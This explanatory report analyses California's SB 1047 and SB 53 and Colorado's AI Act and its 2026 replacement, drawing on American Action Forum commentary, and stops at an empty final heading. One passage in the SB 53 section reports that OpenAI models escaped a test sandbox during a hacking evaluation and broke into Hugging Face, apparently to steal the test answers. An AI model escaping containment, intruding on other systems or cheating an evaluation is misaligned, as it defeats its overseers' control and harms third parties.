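# The American Action Forum on California's SB 1047 and the Colorado AI Act

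## What the American Action Forum is and what it wrote about the two states

The American Action Forum (AAF) is a center-right policy institute in Washington, D.C., that publishes research on economic policy, regulation and technology. One of its analysts has written that state laws on artificial intelligence could raise costs for companies across the country and weaken American competitiveness. She gave California and Colorado as examples.

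The California and Colorado legislatures each passed a prominent AI bill in 2024, but the bills had little in common. California's SB 1047 addressed catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which usually take very large amounts of computing power to train. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Colorado's SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, addressed algorithmic discrimination and became law, though the legislature later delayed and then replaced it. According to *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, Colorado defines algorithmic discrimination as differential "treatment or impact" on the basis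 of protected characteristics that results from the use of an AI system.

The Colorado act places duties on developers, who build or substantially change AI systems, and on deployers, who use them. A software company that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a developer, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring model is both a developer and a deployer.

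### The institute, its leadership and its money

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist, founded the American Action Forum (AAF) in 2009 and is its president. According to his AAF biography, *Douglas Holtz-Eakin*, he was chief economist of the President's Council of Economic Advisers and, from 2003 to 2005, director of the Congressional Budget Office, the nonpartisan office that prepares budget estimates for Congress. On its About page, AAF describes its purpose as promoting "innovative, free-market solutions" and calls itself an independent nonprofit that no political group controls. The leaders listed there include several former Republican officeholders, among them Senator Norm Coleman of Minnesota and Representative Kevin Brady of Texas.

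How independent AAF is of the Republican Party depends on how one views its ties to the American Action Network, which runs advertisements supporting Republican candidates for Congress. InfluenceWatch's *American Action Forum*, a profile on a website that tracks advocacy organizations, reports that the two groups are affiliated. Coleman chairs the Network. In an earlier version of its About page, AAF called the Network its "sister organization", promised to stay neutral in elections itself, and said it left direct lobbying for its proposals largely to the Network. The current page omits that passage.

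The public figures on AAF's funding are old. InfluenceWatch's profile of the group lists revenue of about $5.3 million for 2017, all but about $25,000 of it from contributions. In the other years listed, back to 2011, revenue was between $3.8 million and $5.7 million, and contributions made up at least 96 percent of it. The profile names no donors, so it doesn't show whether AI companies help pay for AAF's technology work.

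AAF states on its page that "As an organization, AAF does not take policy positions." The views in its publications are those of the individual experts. The objections to the laws of California and Colorado therefore belong to the analyst who raised them, not to AAF, and "AAF's view" is shorthand for what she and her colleagues have published.

### Angela Luna's two texts

The analyst is Angela Luna, who covers technology and innovation policy. Her staff page, American Action Forum's *Angela Luna*, says she researches AI policy, "including copyright, workforce, AI openness, privacy, and transparency." She holds a master's degree in public policy and management from Carnegie Mellon University and was previously a Google Public Policy Fellow for the Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington institute. ITIF's *Angela Luna*, a speaker page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation,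 lists the same AAF position and a February 2026 event.

Luna wrote two American Action Forum texts that bear on state AI law, *AI Policy in Transition* and a *Primer* on the Biden administration's approach to AI regulation. Both are undated but refer to Donald Trump as the president-elect, so they date from between the election of November 5, 2024 and the inauguration of January 20, 2025.

*AI Policy in Transition* is mostly about Trump. Luna reviews the executive order on AI that he signed in 2019, expects him to repeal President Biden's, and discusses export controls on AI chips and the military uses of AI. She also thought the new administration would face a choice between backing a single national framework that displaces state AI laws, known as preemption, and letting the states write their own rules. In discussing that choice, she gives California and Colorado as examples of states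 with existing AI laws that "could raise compliance costs for companies nationwide and potentially hinder competitiveness."

That is all she says about the two states. She names no bill or provision and gives no figure. Compliance costs are the costs to a company of meeting a legal rule, including staff time, legal advice, audits and product delays, and she does not say which of these she means. She also hedges twice, with "could" and "potentially".

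The sentence leaves open how a Colorado or California law would raise costs for a company in Ohio. A company that sells the same product in every state may find it cheapest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so a single demanding law could raise its costs nationwide. Or the problem may be keeping track of many different state laws. A legislature can fix the first problem by rewriting the demanding law, but the second would remain even if every law were sensible. Luna's introduction leans toward the second, describing companies juggling 50 rulebooks, but she attributes that argument to people who want a national framework and also gives the case for state-by-state rules. After the sentence on California and Colorado, she again presents the other side, reporting that supporters of state-level rules value their adaptability and think they enable innovation suited to each state.

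The *Primer* makes a stronger claim about costs but is less specific about which states' laws cause them. In its summary, Luna writes that the patchwork of state rules, the critics' word for many differing laws that apply to the same product, is "likely to add costs and confusion to the industry". A few paragraphs later she says it is already adding them, but she gives no evidence for changing the forecast to a present fact. The *Primer* doesn't mention Colorado, and it mentions California only once, as one of the states where legislators had introduced the most AI bills.

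### Which California laws she could have meant

Her sentence is about laws that states "have enacted", so it cannot accurately refer to SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill on September 29, 2024, more than five weeks before she could have called Trump president-elect, and it never imposed compliance costs on anyone. She may still have had it loosely in mind, because it was widely debated that year.

California had enacted plenty of other AI laws by then. In his veto message, Newsom pointed to 17 AI bills he had signed in the preceding weeks, and Fortune (2024) mentioned measures against election deepfakes and a requirement to watermark AI-generated content among them. *A delicate balance*, from the law firm Linklaters, added the protection of children and workers and measures against AI-generated misinformation. *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, from the think tank Foundation for Research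 on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), counts 24 California AI laws across the 2024 and 2025 sessions. Another candidate among these is a law that makes developers disclose the sources of their training data. Newsom signed it in September 2024, so the timing fits. The count also includes a law requiring frontier developers to publish risk frameworks and another on companion chatbots, but both came in 2025, too late for Luna's text.

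Of the laws in place, the watermarking and training-data laws fit her description best. They apply to companies that build generative AI systems. Such a company normally offers the same model in every state, so the cost of complying in California easily becomes part of the cost of the whole product. The election deepfake laws fit less well because they mostly concern political content and the platforms that carry it. This is a guess about what Luna meant, and she may not have had a particular statute in mind.

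Luna was almost certainly referring to Colorado's comprehensive AI law, which Gross (2025), in *California v Colorado*, contrasted with California's incremental approach. The law was originally due to take effect in February 2026, and Axios' *Three state AI laws we're watching* (2025) reported that lawmakers then moved the date to June 30 of that year. Companies may have spent money preparing for the act, but nobody had yet had to comply with it when Luna wrote, at the turn of 2025, so the evidence supported no claim stronger than "could raise".

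### What else AAF has published

Luna's two texts name neither SB 1047 nor the Colorado AI Act, and AAF's guide to its AI work, *Compendium of AAF Insights on Artificial Intelligence*, lists no piece devoted to either. The compendium has five themes, ranging from export controls to children's safety online, and lists three pieces under legislation and governance: Luna's two and one on the comments interested parties submitted for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In its introduction to that theme, AAF also writes that states are "creating confusion and fragmentation" by stepping in with their own rules. The compendium is undated, but the title of the third piece calls the Action Plan "forthcoming", and the administration released the plan in July 2025, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). The compendium is therefore probably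 older than that and doesn't show what AAF has published since.

The American Action Forum (AAF) analyzes individual AI bills in Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, which it has maintained into 2026, summarizes each federal bill, explains how agencies would implement and enforce it, and comments on its likely effects. The tracker does not cover state bills, which may be part of the reason AAF did not analyze SB 1047 or the Colorado act in the same way.

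Other institutes that are wary of AI regulation addressed the two bills directly. On the day of the veto, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation published a statement, *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024), which described SB 1047 as imposing extensive compliance burdens on companies that develop large models. The R Street Institute's *Colorado's AI law sparks regret* discusses Colorado's law and calls for a national AI framework. These arguments overlap with Luna's, but they are more specific and are the institutes' own.

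### Three objections, and how far AAF's words support each

Opponents of the two bills have objected that the bills cost too much to comply with, expose developers to liability, and harm innovation. They often raise these objections together, but the claims are separate and need different evidence. For example, a law can be expensive without creating much legal risk or preventing innovation.

The objection about compliance cost is AAF's own; Luna makes it in both texts and in her own voice. Neither text estimates the cost of any state AI law, which is a little surprising from an institute that advertises data-driven work and has put numbers on policies it dislikes before. InfluenceWatch cites AAF's 2019 estimate that the Green New Deal, a package of climate and economic proposals, would cost between $53 trillion and $91 trillion over ten years. Luna also doesn't say whose costs she means.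 SB 1047 would have fallen mainly on the few developers able to spend $100 million on training a model, while Colorado's act also covered deployers, who can include ordinary employers and lenders. "Companies nationwide" could mean either group, and the total cost would be very different for each.

Liability does not come up in either text. A company is liable when a court or regulator can hold it legally responsible for a harm. In Colorado's act, that responsibility depended on reasonable care, which means taking the precautions a sensible party would take in the same position. As Axios quoted the act, developers of "high-risk" systems had to use such care against "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Deployers owed reasonable care too, according to *What's Next for State AI Regulation*, a survey by the law firm Jenner & Block. A developer can object that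 the standard does not spell out every precaution in advance, so a company may learn only afterwards, from a regulator or a judge, whether it did enough. Defenders can reply that courts have long applied reasonable care to other products and professions. Luna takes no side in that dispute, because she does not discuss duties of care, lawsuits or penalties under state law.

Her support is partial on innovation. In the sentence about California and Colorado, she refers to "competitiveness", which is standing relative to rivals, for Luna chiefly China. A cost that American companies bear and Chinese ones escape could damage competitiveness even if the Americans kept inventing at the same rate. She does connect state laws with slower innovation in the introduction to *AI Policy in Transition*, but there she is reporting what supporters of a national framework argue. She closes the piece by asking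 policymakers to make sure that regulation "does not stifle technological progress", but she is referring to regulation in general.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the objection to SB 1047 on innovation grounds came from other groups: Google, Meta, OpenAI and several technology industry associations. They predicted that the bill would hamper innovation and undermine both Californian and American competitiveness, because it regulated how companies develop models rather than the harms people cause by using them.

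## California's SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, and the legislature passed the final version on August 28 and 29, 2024.

### Which models and companies came under the bill

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, estimated that the most advanced models of the day had taken roughly a tenth of that number of operations to train. No company was yet known to have built a new model that met the bill's conditions.

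The bill set a separate threshold for companies that fine-tune someone else's covered model, which means training it further on additional data. Such a company would have become a developer in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so at those prices a company could have spent $29 million on fine-tuning without taking on any duties. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the operation counts every year. Apart from inflation adjustments, only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts.

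### What developers owed, and to whom they answered

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the model and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities, how the tests accounted for later modifications, and when the developer would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy.

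Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to replicate its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From January 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

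SB 1047 set a high threshold for critical harm. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms counted only if they were comparably grave. The bill excluded harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

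The bill would have let the attorney general enforce these requirements through civil lawsuits. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. For a $100 million training run, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought injunctions, damages and punitive damages.

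Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defends the bill against its critics, misreads the attorney general's power to sue. It says the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The final text required actual or imminent harm only for civil penalties, and ordinary injury or property damage was enough. The attorney general could seek an injunction without waiting for harm, although California courts grant one only against a threat of irreparable injury.

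### What the August amendments removed

Wiener had narrowed the bill two weeks before it passed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator, and moved its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. He removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications, civil penalties for violations that neither caused harm nor threatened it imminently, and a requirement that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices. He also replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care.

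Brookings reports that the AI company Anthropic had asked for the limit on enforcement before harm occurs, and judges that this limit significantly weakened the bill's protection. Some other changes strengthened the bill, such as moving the start of outside audits from 2028 in the June version to 2026 in the final one.

### A worked example of liability

Suppose a large lab spends $150 million on computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, then releases it for anyone to download. A startup spends $50,000 fine-tuning a copy so that it no longer refuses requests for help with hacking. A user then uses the startup's version to get precise instructions for attacking a power grid, and the attack does $700 million of damage.

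As a developer, the lab owed every duty described above. The startup had no duties under SB 1047 because it spent far less than $10 million. The bill left other law in place, so the startup could still face an ordinary negligence suit, and the user would face criminal charges.

To win a penalty from the lab, the attorney general would have had to show that the lab broke one of its duties and that the violation caused the damage. The disaster alone would not have proved a violation. A court would have considered the quality of the lab's protocol, whether the lab had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the lab had investigated the risk. None of these factors was conclusive. A lab would have had a good defense if it had tested whether cheap fine-tuning would remove its safeguards, found little danger and matched its competitors' precautions, but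 a lab that never ran the test would have struggled to defend itself.

The attorney general would also have needed to show that the lab's model made a material difference. Calvin explains that the original developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. If the case succeeded, the penalty could reach $15 million. Damages had no such cap, and with $700 million in losses, they would have been the lab's main concern.

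The lab's lawyers would surely also have raised a drafting problem in the bill. Many of the duties extended to "covered model derivatives", but the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, that definition leaves out the startup's $50,000 version, which the legislature can hardly have intended. The attorney general could have answered that the lab's own model had materially enabled the attack, and that the lab's protocol had to deal with modifications at any price. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide the question.

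### The critics' case and the supporters' replies

Critics of SB 1047 differed over who would bear its costs. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation complained of extensive burdens on companies that build large models, while others said small companies would suffer. The Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li warned of harm to "budding coders and entrepreneurs", and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said new developers would need substantial upfront investment. Luna of the American Action Forum (AAF) made a general point about compliance costs but did not apply it to this bill.

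Supporters had a good answer to concerns about small companies. As Brookings pointed out, a business that didn't spend $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no developer duties. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of training costs. That was wrong about the final text but had some basis in the June version, which set no dollar threshold for fine-tuning. Even under that version, a company's fine-tuning had to use 3 × 10^25 operations to be covered, about three times what the most advanced models of the day had taken to train from scratch.

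The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous" for the large developers, because the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures the companies already claimed to follow. This is a fair reply about testing, but a weaker one about the annual audits and signed statements, which would have turned voluntary practices into legal obligations. The committee did not estimate their cost, so "not onerous" is as much a judgment as "extensive".

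Some of the liability arguments were mistaken. Y Combinator, a startup investor, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, and the August amendments removed the bill's perjury clause. A group of Caltech researchers objected that nobody could guarantee a model's safety, but the version they were criticizing explicitly did not require certainty.

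The objection that the bill was vague is harder to dismiss. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, complaining of a "chillingly vague enforcement regime". Brookings replied that existing law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care. But a lab cannot learn from court precedents how many tests for bioweapons knowledge are enough. The bill would have compared each developer with its peers, which in practice would have let the leading labs set much of the standard themselves. Developers would then have had something concrete to follow, but only after the industry had settled on a practice.

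The critics' strongest argument concerned open models, which anyone can download and change. Li argued that the shutdown requirement would put an end to them, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The final text addressed this objection by limiting the requirement to models that the developer controlled. A deeper problem remained over who was responsible for altered models. Under the June version, the original developer stayed responsible until somebody had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third as much computing power as its training took. The legislature's committee analysts doubted that anyone could fine-tune a model with that much. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments. They also cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100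 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported training data.

The amendments softened the duty to reasonable care but left the large gap between those two quantities. Brookings acknowledges that people can strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might therefore find it careless to release a dangerous model openly. It replies that a jury might reach the same verdict under existing law. So the bill would probably have discouraged the open release of the most dangerous models. Supporters could reasonably call that its purpose, but it was a drawback for open development that the thresholds did not remove.

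The Chamber of Progress predicted that technology companies would flee California, and CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have put California's place as the global AI hub at "tremendous risk". Neither prediction fits easily with the bill's definition of a developer, which depended on computing power and cost, not on where a company had its offices. Moving to Texas would not obviously have helped a company that still offered its model in California. Supporters also pointed to CalCompute, a public computing cluster the bill proposed for startups and researchers, although it depended on future funding.

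Eight members of Congress from California also opposed the bill and called the dangers it was meant to address "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

### Newsom's reasons

Governor Newsom gave different reasons from most of the critics. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of September 29, 2024, he faulted the bill for deciding which models to regulate by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, because it didn't consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

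Newsom shared only one of the industry's three objections, the one about innovation. His veto message refers to curtailing "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", but offers no evidence that the bill would do so. The message does not mention compliance cost. Newsom did not object to liability, and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" to be clear and enforceable.

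Newsom's main complaint, that the bill missed small but dangerous models, is in tension with the complaint about cost. The $100 million threshold spared startups and universities, and a law that covered such models would have applied to some of them. He did have a point about the threshold. The committee's analysts had written that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day cause critical harm, and the state agency could not have lowered the dollar threshold to cover a model that cost less to train.

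Newsom also rejected the view that only the federal government should make such rules, which OpenAI had argued for because the bill dealt with national security risks. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it rested on evidence. The veto therefore offers little support for Luna's worry about differing state laws.

### SB 53, the law that followed

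After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers and policy experts for recommendations, and they reported in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management, having them disclose the evidence behind it, and giving the state the power to verify their claims.

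SB 53 kept SB 1047's published safety framework, incident reports to the state and whistleblower protections. It dropped the requirements for audits and a shutdown capability, as Mission Local reports. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes liability provisions that Wiener traded away after industry lobbying. Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047. Late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments without any systematic way to check them.

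SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. That summer, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, when the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed the attack, although SB 53 did not require it to. The public broadcaster KQED explains in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that companies must report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that safety evaluations are exempt.

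Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right that the bill's 72-hour reporting requirement would have applied, though reporting an escape does not prevent it. The bill counted a model's unrequested autonomous behavior, and the failure of controls on it, as safety incidents, and made no exception for tests. The attorney general would still have had to argue that the escape "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm, which is a much bigger event than the theft of test answers.

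The law's first year provides less evidence about cost. SB 53 mostly requires companies to write, publish and report things, which should be cheap for a business that trains frontier models. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If companies aren't complying, an absence of complaints about expense would be very weak evidence that compliance is cheap.

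There is no sign that SB 53 stopped innovation. Ziosi notes striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after it passed. That counts against the gloomiest predictions about any state regulation of frontier models, but it doesn't vindicate SB 1047, because SB 53 lacked the audits, shutdown rule and liability that SB 1047's critics feared most.

Some large developers have since become more willing to accept regulation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's leaders called for a stronger SB 53. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company also supported two new California laws on AI auditing, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that a California-specific regime could add to fragmentation. The laws set criteria for independent verifiers and create a register of auditors, which the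 state must set up by January 1, 2029.

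## The Colorado AI Act, its delay and its replacement

Colorado's act, unlike SB 1047, covered ordinary businesses that built or used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations on May 17, 2024. In a letter to legislators, quoted on the legal blog Health Law Advisor, he described Colorado as "among the first in the country" to attempt AI regulation on such a scale.

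### What the 2024 act covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as signed, defined an AI system as "high-risk" if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a Colorado resident's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the price or terms of any of these.

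An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome. A company therefore couldn't avoid the act by having a person make the final choice. If a recruiter relied on a program's ranking of applicants, the program was high-risk. Spreadsheets, spam filters and most chatbots were not high-risk unless somebody used them for such decisions.

The duty of reasonable care applied only to *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it mostly required precautions against conduct that other laws already prohibited. The act exempted systems that a company used solely to test itself for discrimination, or solely to widen its pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

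### A hiring tool under the 2024 act

Suppose a software firm with 30 employees sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a Denver warehouse company with 200 employees uses it to choose whom to interview. A thousand Colorado residents apply, and the company rejects 900 of them because of their ranking.

The act had no exemption for small developers like the software firm. The firm had to tell the employer the program's purpose and limitations, what kinds of data it had trained the program on, and how it had tested for discrimination. It also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it sold and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the program had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and every customer it knew of.

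The employer had more to do. It needed a risk management program and an impact assessment, and it had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial modification to the AI program. The assessment had to describe that program's purpose, data and performance, and analyze any risk of discrimination. The employer also had to check each year that the AI program wasn't discriminating, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general within 90 days.

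Before the decision, the employer had to tell all 1,000 applicants that it was using the program. Afterwards, it had to give each of the 900 rejected applicants a statement of the main reasons, including how the program had contributed and where its data came from. These applicants could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

An employer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the assessments and a public statement about its systems. To qualify, it had to use the AI system as the seller intended, not train the system on the employer's own data, and share any suitable assessment the seller had provided. It still had to use reasonable care and give applicants all the notices.

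If the program marked down gaps in work history and so rejected many women who took time off to raise children, only the attorney general could have enforced the act against either company. A company that had carried out the act's specific duties and followed the attorney general's rules would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have rebutted that presumption. A company would also have had a defense if it found and fixed the violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk. SB 1047 would have given developers no comparable presumption.

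The act treated a violation as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law. The maximum penalty under that law is $20,000 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). If the employer had failed to send the 900 statements and a court had counted each missing statement as a separate violation, the maximum would have been $18 million. The actual penalty would probably have been far smaller, but a warehouse company's lawyers would still have had to consider that risk.

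### The case for the act and the cost of complying

A woman the program rejected would ordinarily have no way of knowing that it had marked her down, and the employer might not know either. Discrimination law may already give her a claim, but she cannot use it unless she suspects something. The act's notices would have given her a starting point, and its assessment requirement would have made the employer look for the problem before she applied.

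Consumer groups have made a broader case for regulating such tools. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) refers to "myriad harms" from automated technology in consequential decisions. Supporters of a stronger law could object that the 2024 act gave the woman no right to sue under it and let companies withhold trade secrets from her.

The text of the act supports Luna's claim that the states' laws could raise compliance costs. The employer would have needed staff or consultants to write the risk program and the yearly assessments. Much of that work depends on how many AI systems a company uses, so it would be a greater burden for a company with 60 workers than for one with 6,000. The 30-person software firm would have had to write the same kinds of documents as a much larger competitor.

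The legislature tried to limit the cost. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment done for another law counted if it was reasonably similar. The risk program had to be reasonable for the company's size. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms, and banks whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements, automatically counted as compliant.

The act's total cost is unknown. In August 2025 the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado think tank, forecast that the act would reduce employment and economic output in the state. Any such forecast can change a great deal with small changes in its assumptions about how many businesses the law would cover, what each would spend, and how far they would cut hiring or investment in response. The legislature later repealed the act before it took effect, so nobody measured the cost of compliance and the forecast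 cannot be checked against results.

### The delay and the lawsuit

The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, so Polis called a special session that August, where the bills stalled again. As Arnold & Porter recount, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the original act, then proposed the delay that moved the date to June 30, 2026. Polis assembled a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement. On March 17, 2026, the group proposed a narrower law focused on transparency and notice, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026).

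Before the legislature acted on that proposal, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that xAI argued that the act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and denied equal protection of the laws. The company alleged that the act would make developers give up objective truth-seeking and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026).

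The speech argument applies poorly to most of what a chatbot does, because the act's main duties would have covered Grok only when someone used it to help make one of the listed decisions. They would not have covered its answers to ordinary questions about race. But xAI could reply that customers might build a hiring tool on Grok, and that the company would then have to worry about how the model judged people.

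The federal government joined the lawsuit on April 24, about four months after an executive order had criticized state laws on algorithmic discrimination. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. That description of the exemption is broader than the act's text, which exempted efforts to expand the pool of applicants. Expanding the pool is different from favoring some applicants in the final selection.

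The department's other argument is harder to answer. Its complaint predicted that companies would watch for disparities between groups and adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared. The employer in the example could sensibly ask the software firm to stop penalizing career gaps that have nothing to do with job performance. But it could also add points to every woman's score, which would itself treat applicants differently by sex. Although the act required only reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, an employer unsure which disparities were unlawful would have had a reason to remove them all.

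No judge has ruled on these arguments. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause that the parties had jointly requested. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Weiser from starting an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur before a cutoff date. That date is 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction request that xAI had yet to file. The order protects other companies as well as xAI and covers any replacement law from the same legislative session.

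Legislators introduced that replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it six days later, and it became law that month, weeks before the 2024 act would have taken effect.

### The same hiring tool under SB 26-189

The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces "artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology", a broader term that can include older scoring software. The technology must "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and actually affects the outcome. The 2024 act required only that the output could have changed the outcome.

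For the two companies in the example, the duties compare as follows.

| Duty | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies: preventing discrimination | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | No separate duty of care; existing discrimination laws apply |
| Software firm: information for the employer | Uses, training data, limitations, discrimination testing and data governance | Uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions and notice of important updates |
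| Software firm: other duties | Public statement; reports of discrimination to the attorney general and customers | Three years of compliance records |
| Employer: internal work | Risk program, yearly impact assessment and yearly review | Three years of compliance records |
| Employer: before the decision | Notice to each applicant, normally sent directly | Clear notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
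| Employer: after a rejection | Reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Plain explanation within 30 days; on request, instructions for correcting data and human review if commercially reasonable |

The changes address much of the cost objection for the 200-person employer, because it no longer needs the risk program or the assessments. It must still write to the 900 rejected applicants. If one in twenty asks for human review, a trained person has to reconsider 45 applications and may not simply defer to the ranking. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take 15 hours.

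A 40-person employer gains less from the change, because the 2024 act would already have excused it from most of the internal work if it met the conditions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, points out that the new law applies to organizations of any size. The small employer must therefore still explain its decisions and offer reviews, although it no longer has the separate duty of reasonable care.

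The new law is more mixed on liability. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix seems possible, unless the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period provision expires at the start of 2030. The attorney general is still the only enforcer of the law's notice and disclosure rules, and the maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation.

If a rejected applicant sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between the software firm and the employer according to how much each was to blame. The firm is not liable for a use it neither intended nor advertised. If it sold the program only for scheduling interviews, and the employer used it to reject people, the employer would be liable for any resulting discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*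 (2026) reported that Polis had released draft language with a similar division in March.

However, the new law expressly states that developers can be liable in these discrimination suits. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's own discrimination. The 30-person firm therefore cannot rely on customers' promises to cover its damages, but it can still buy insurance.

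### What critics still dispute

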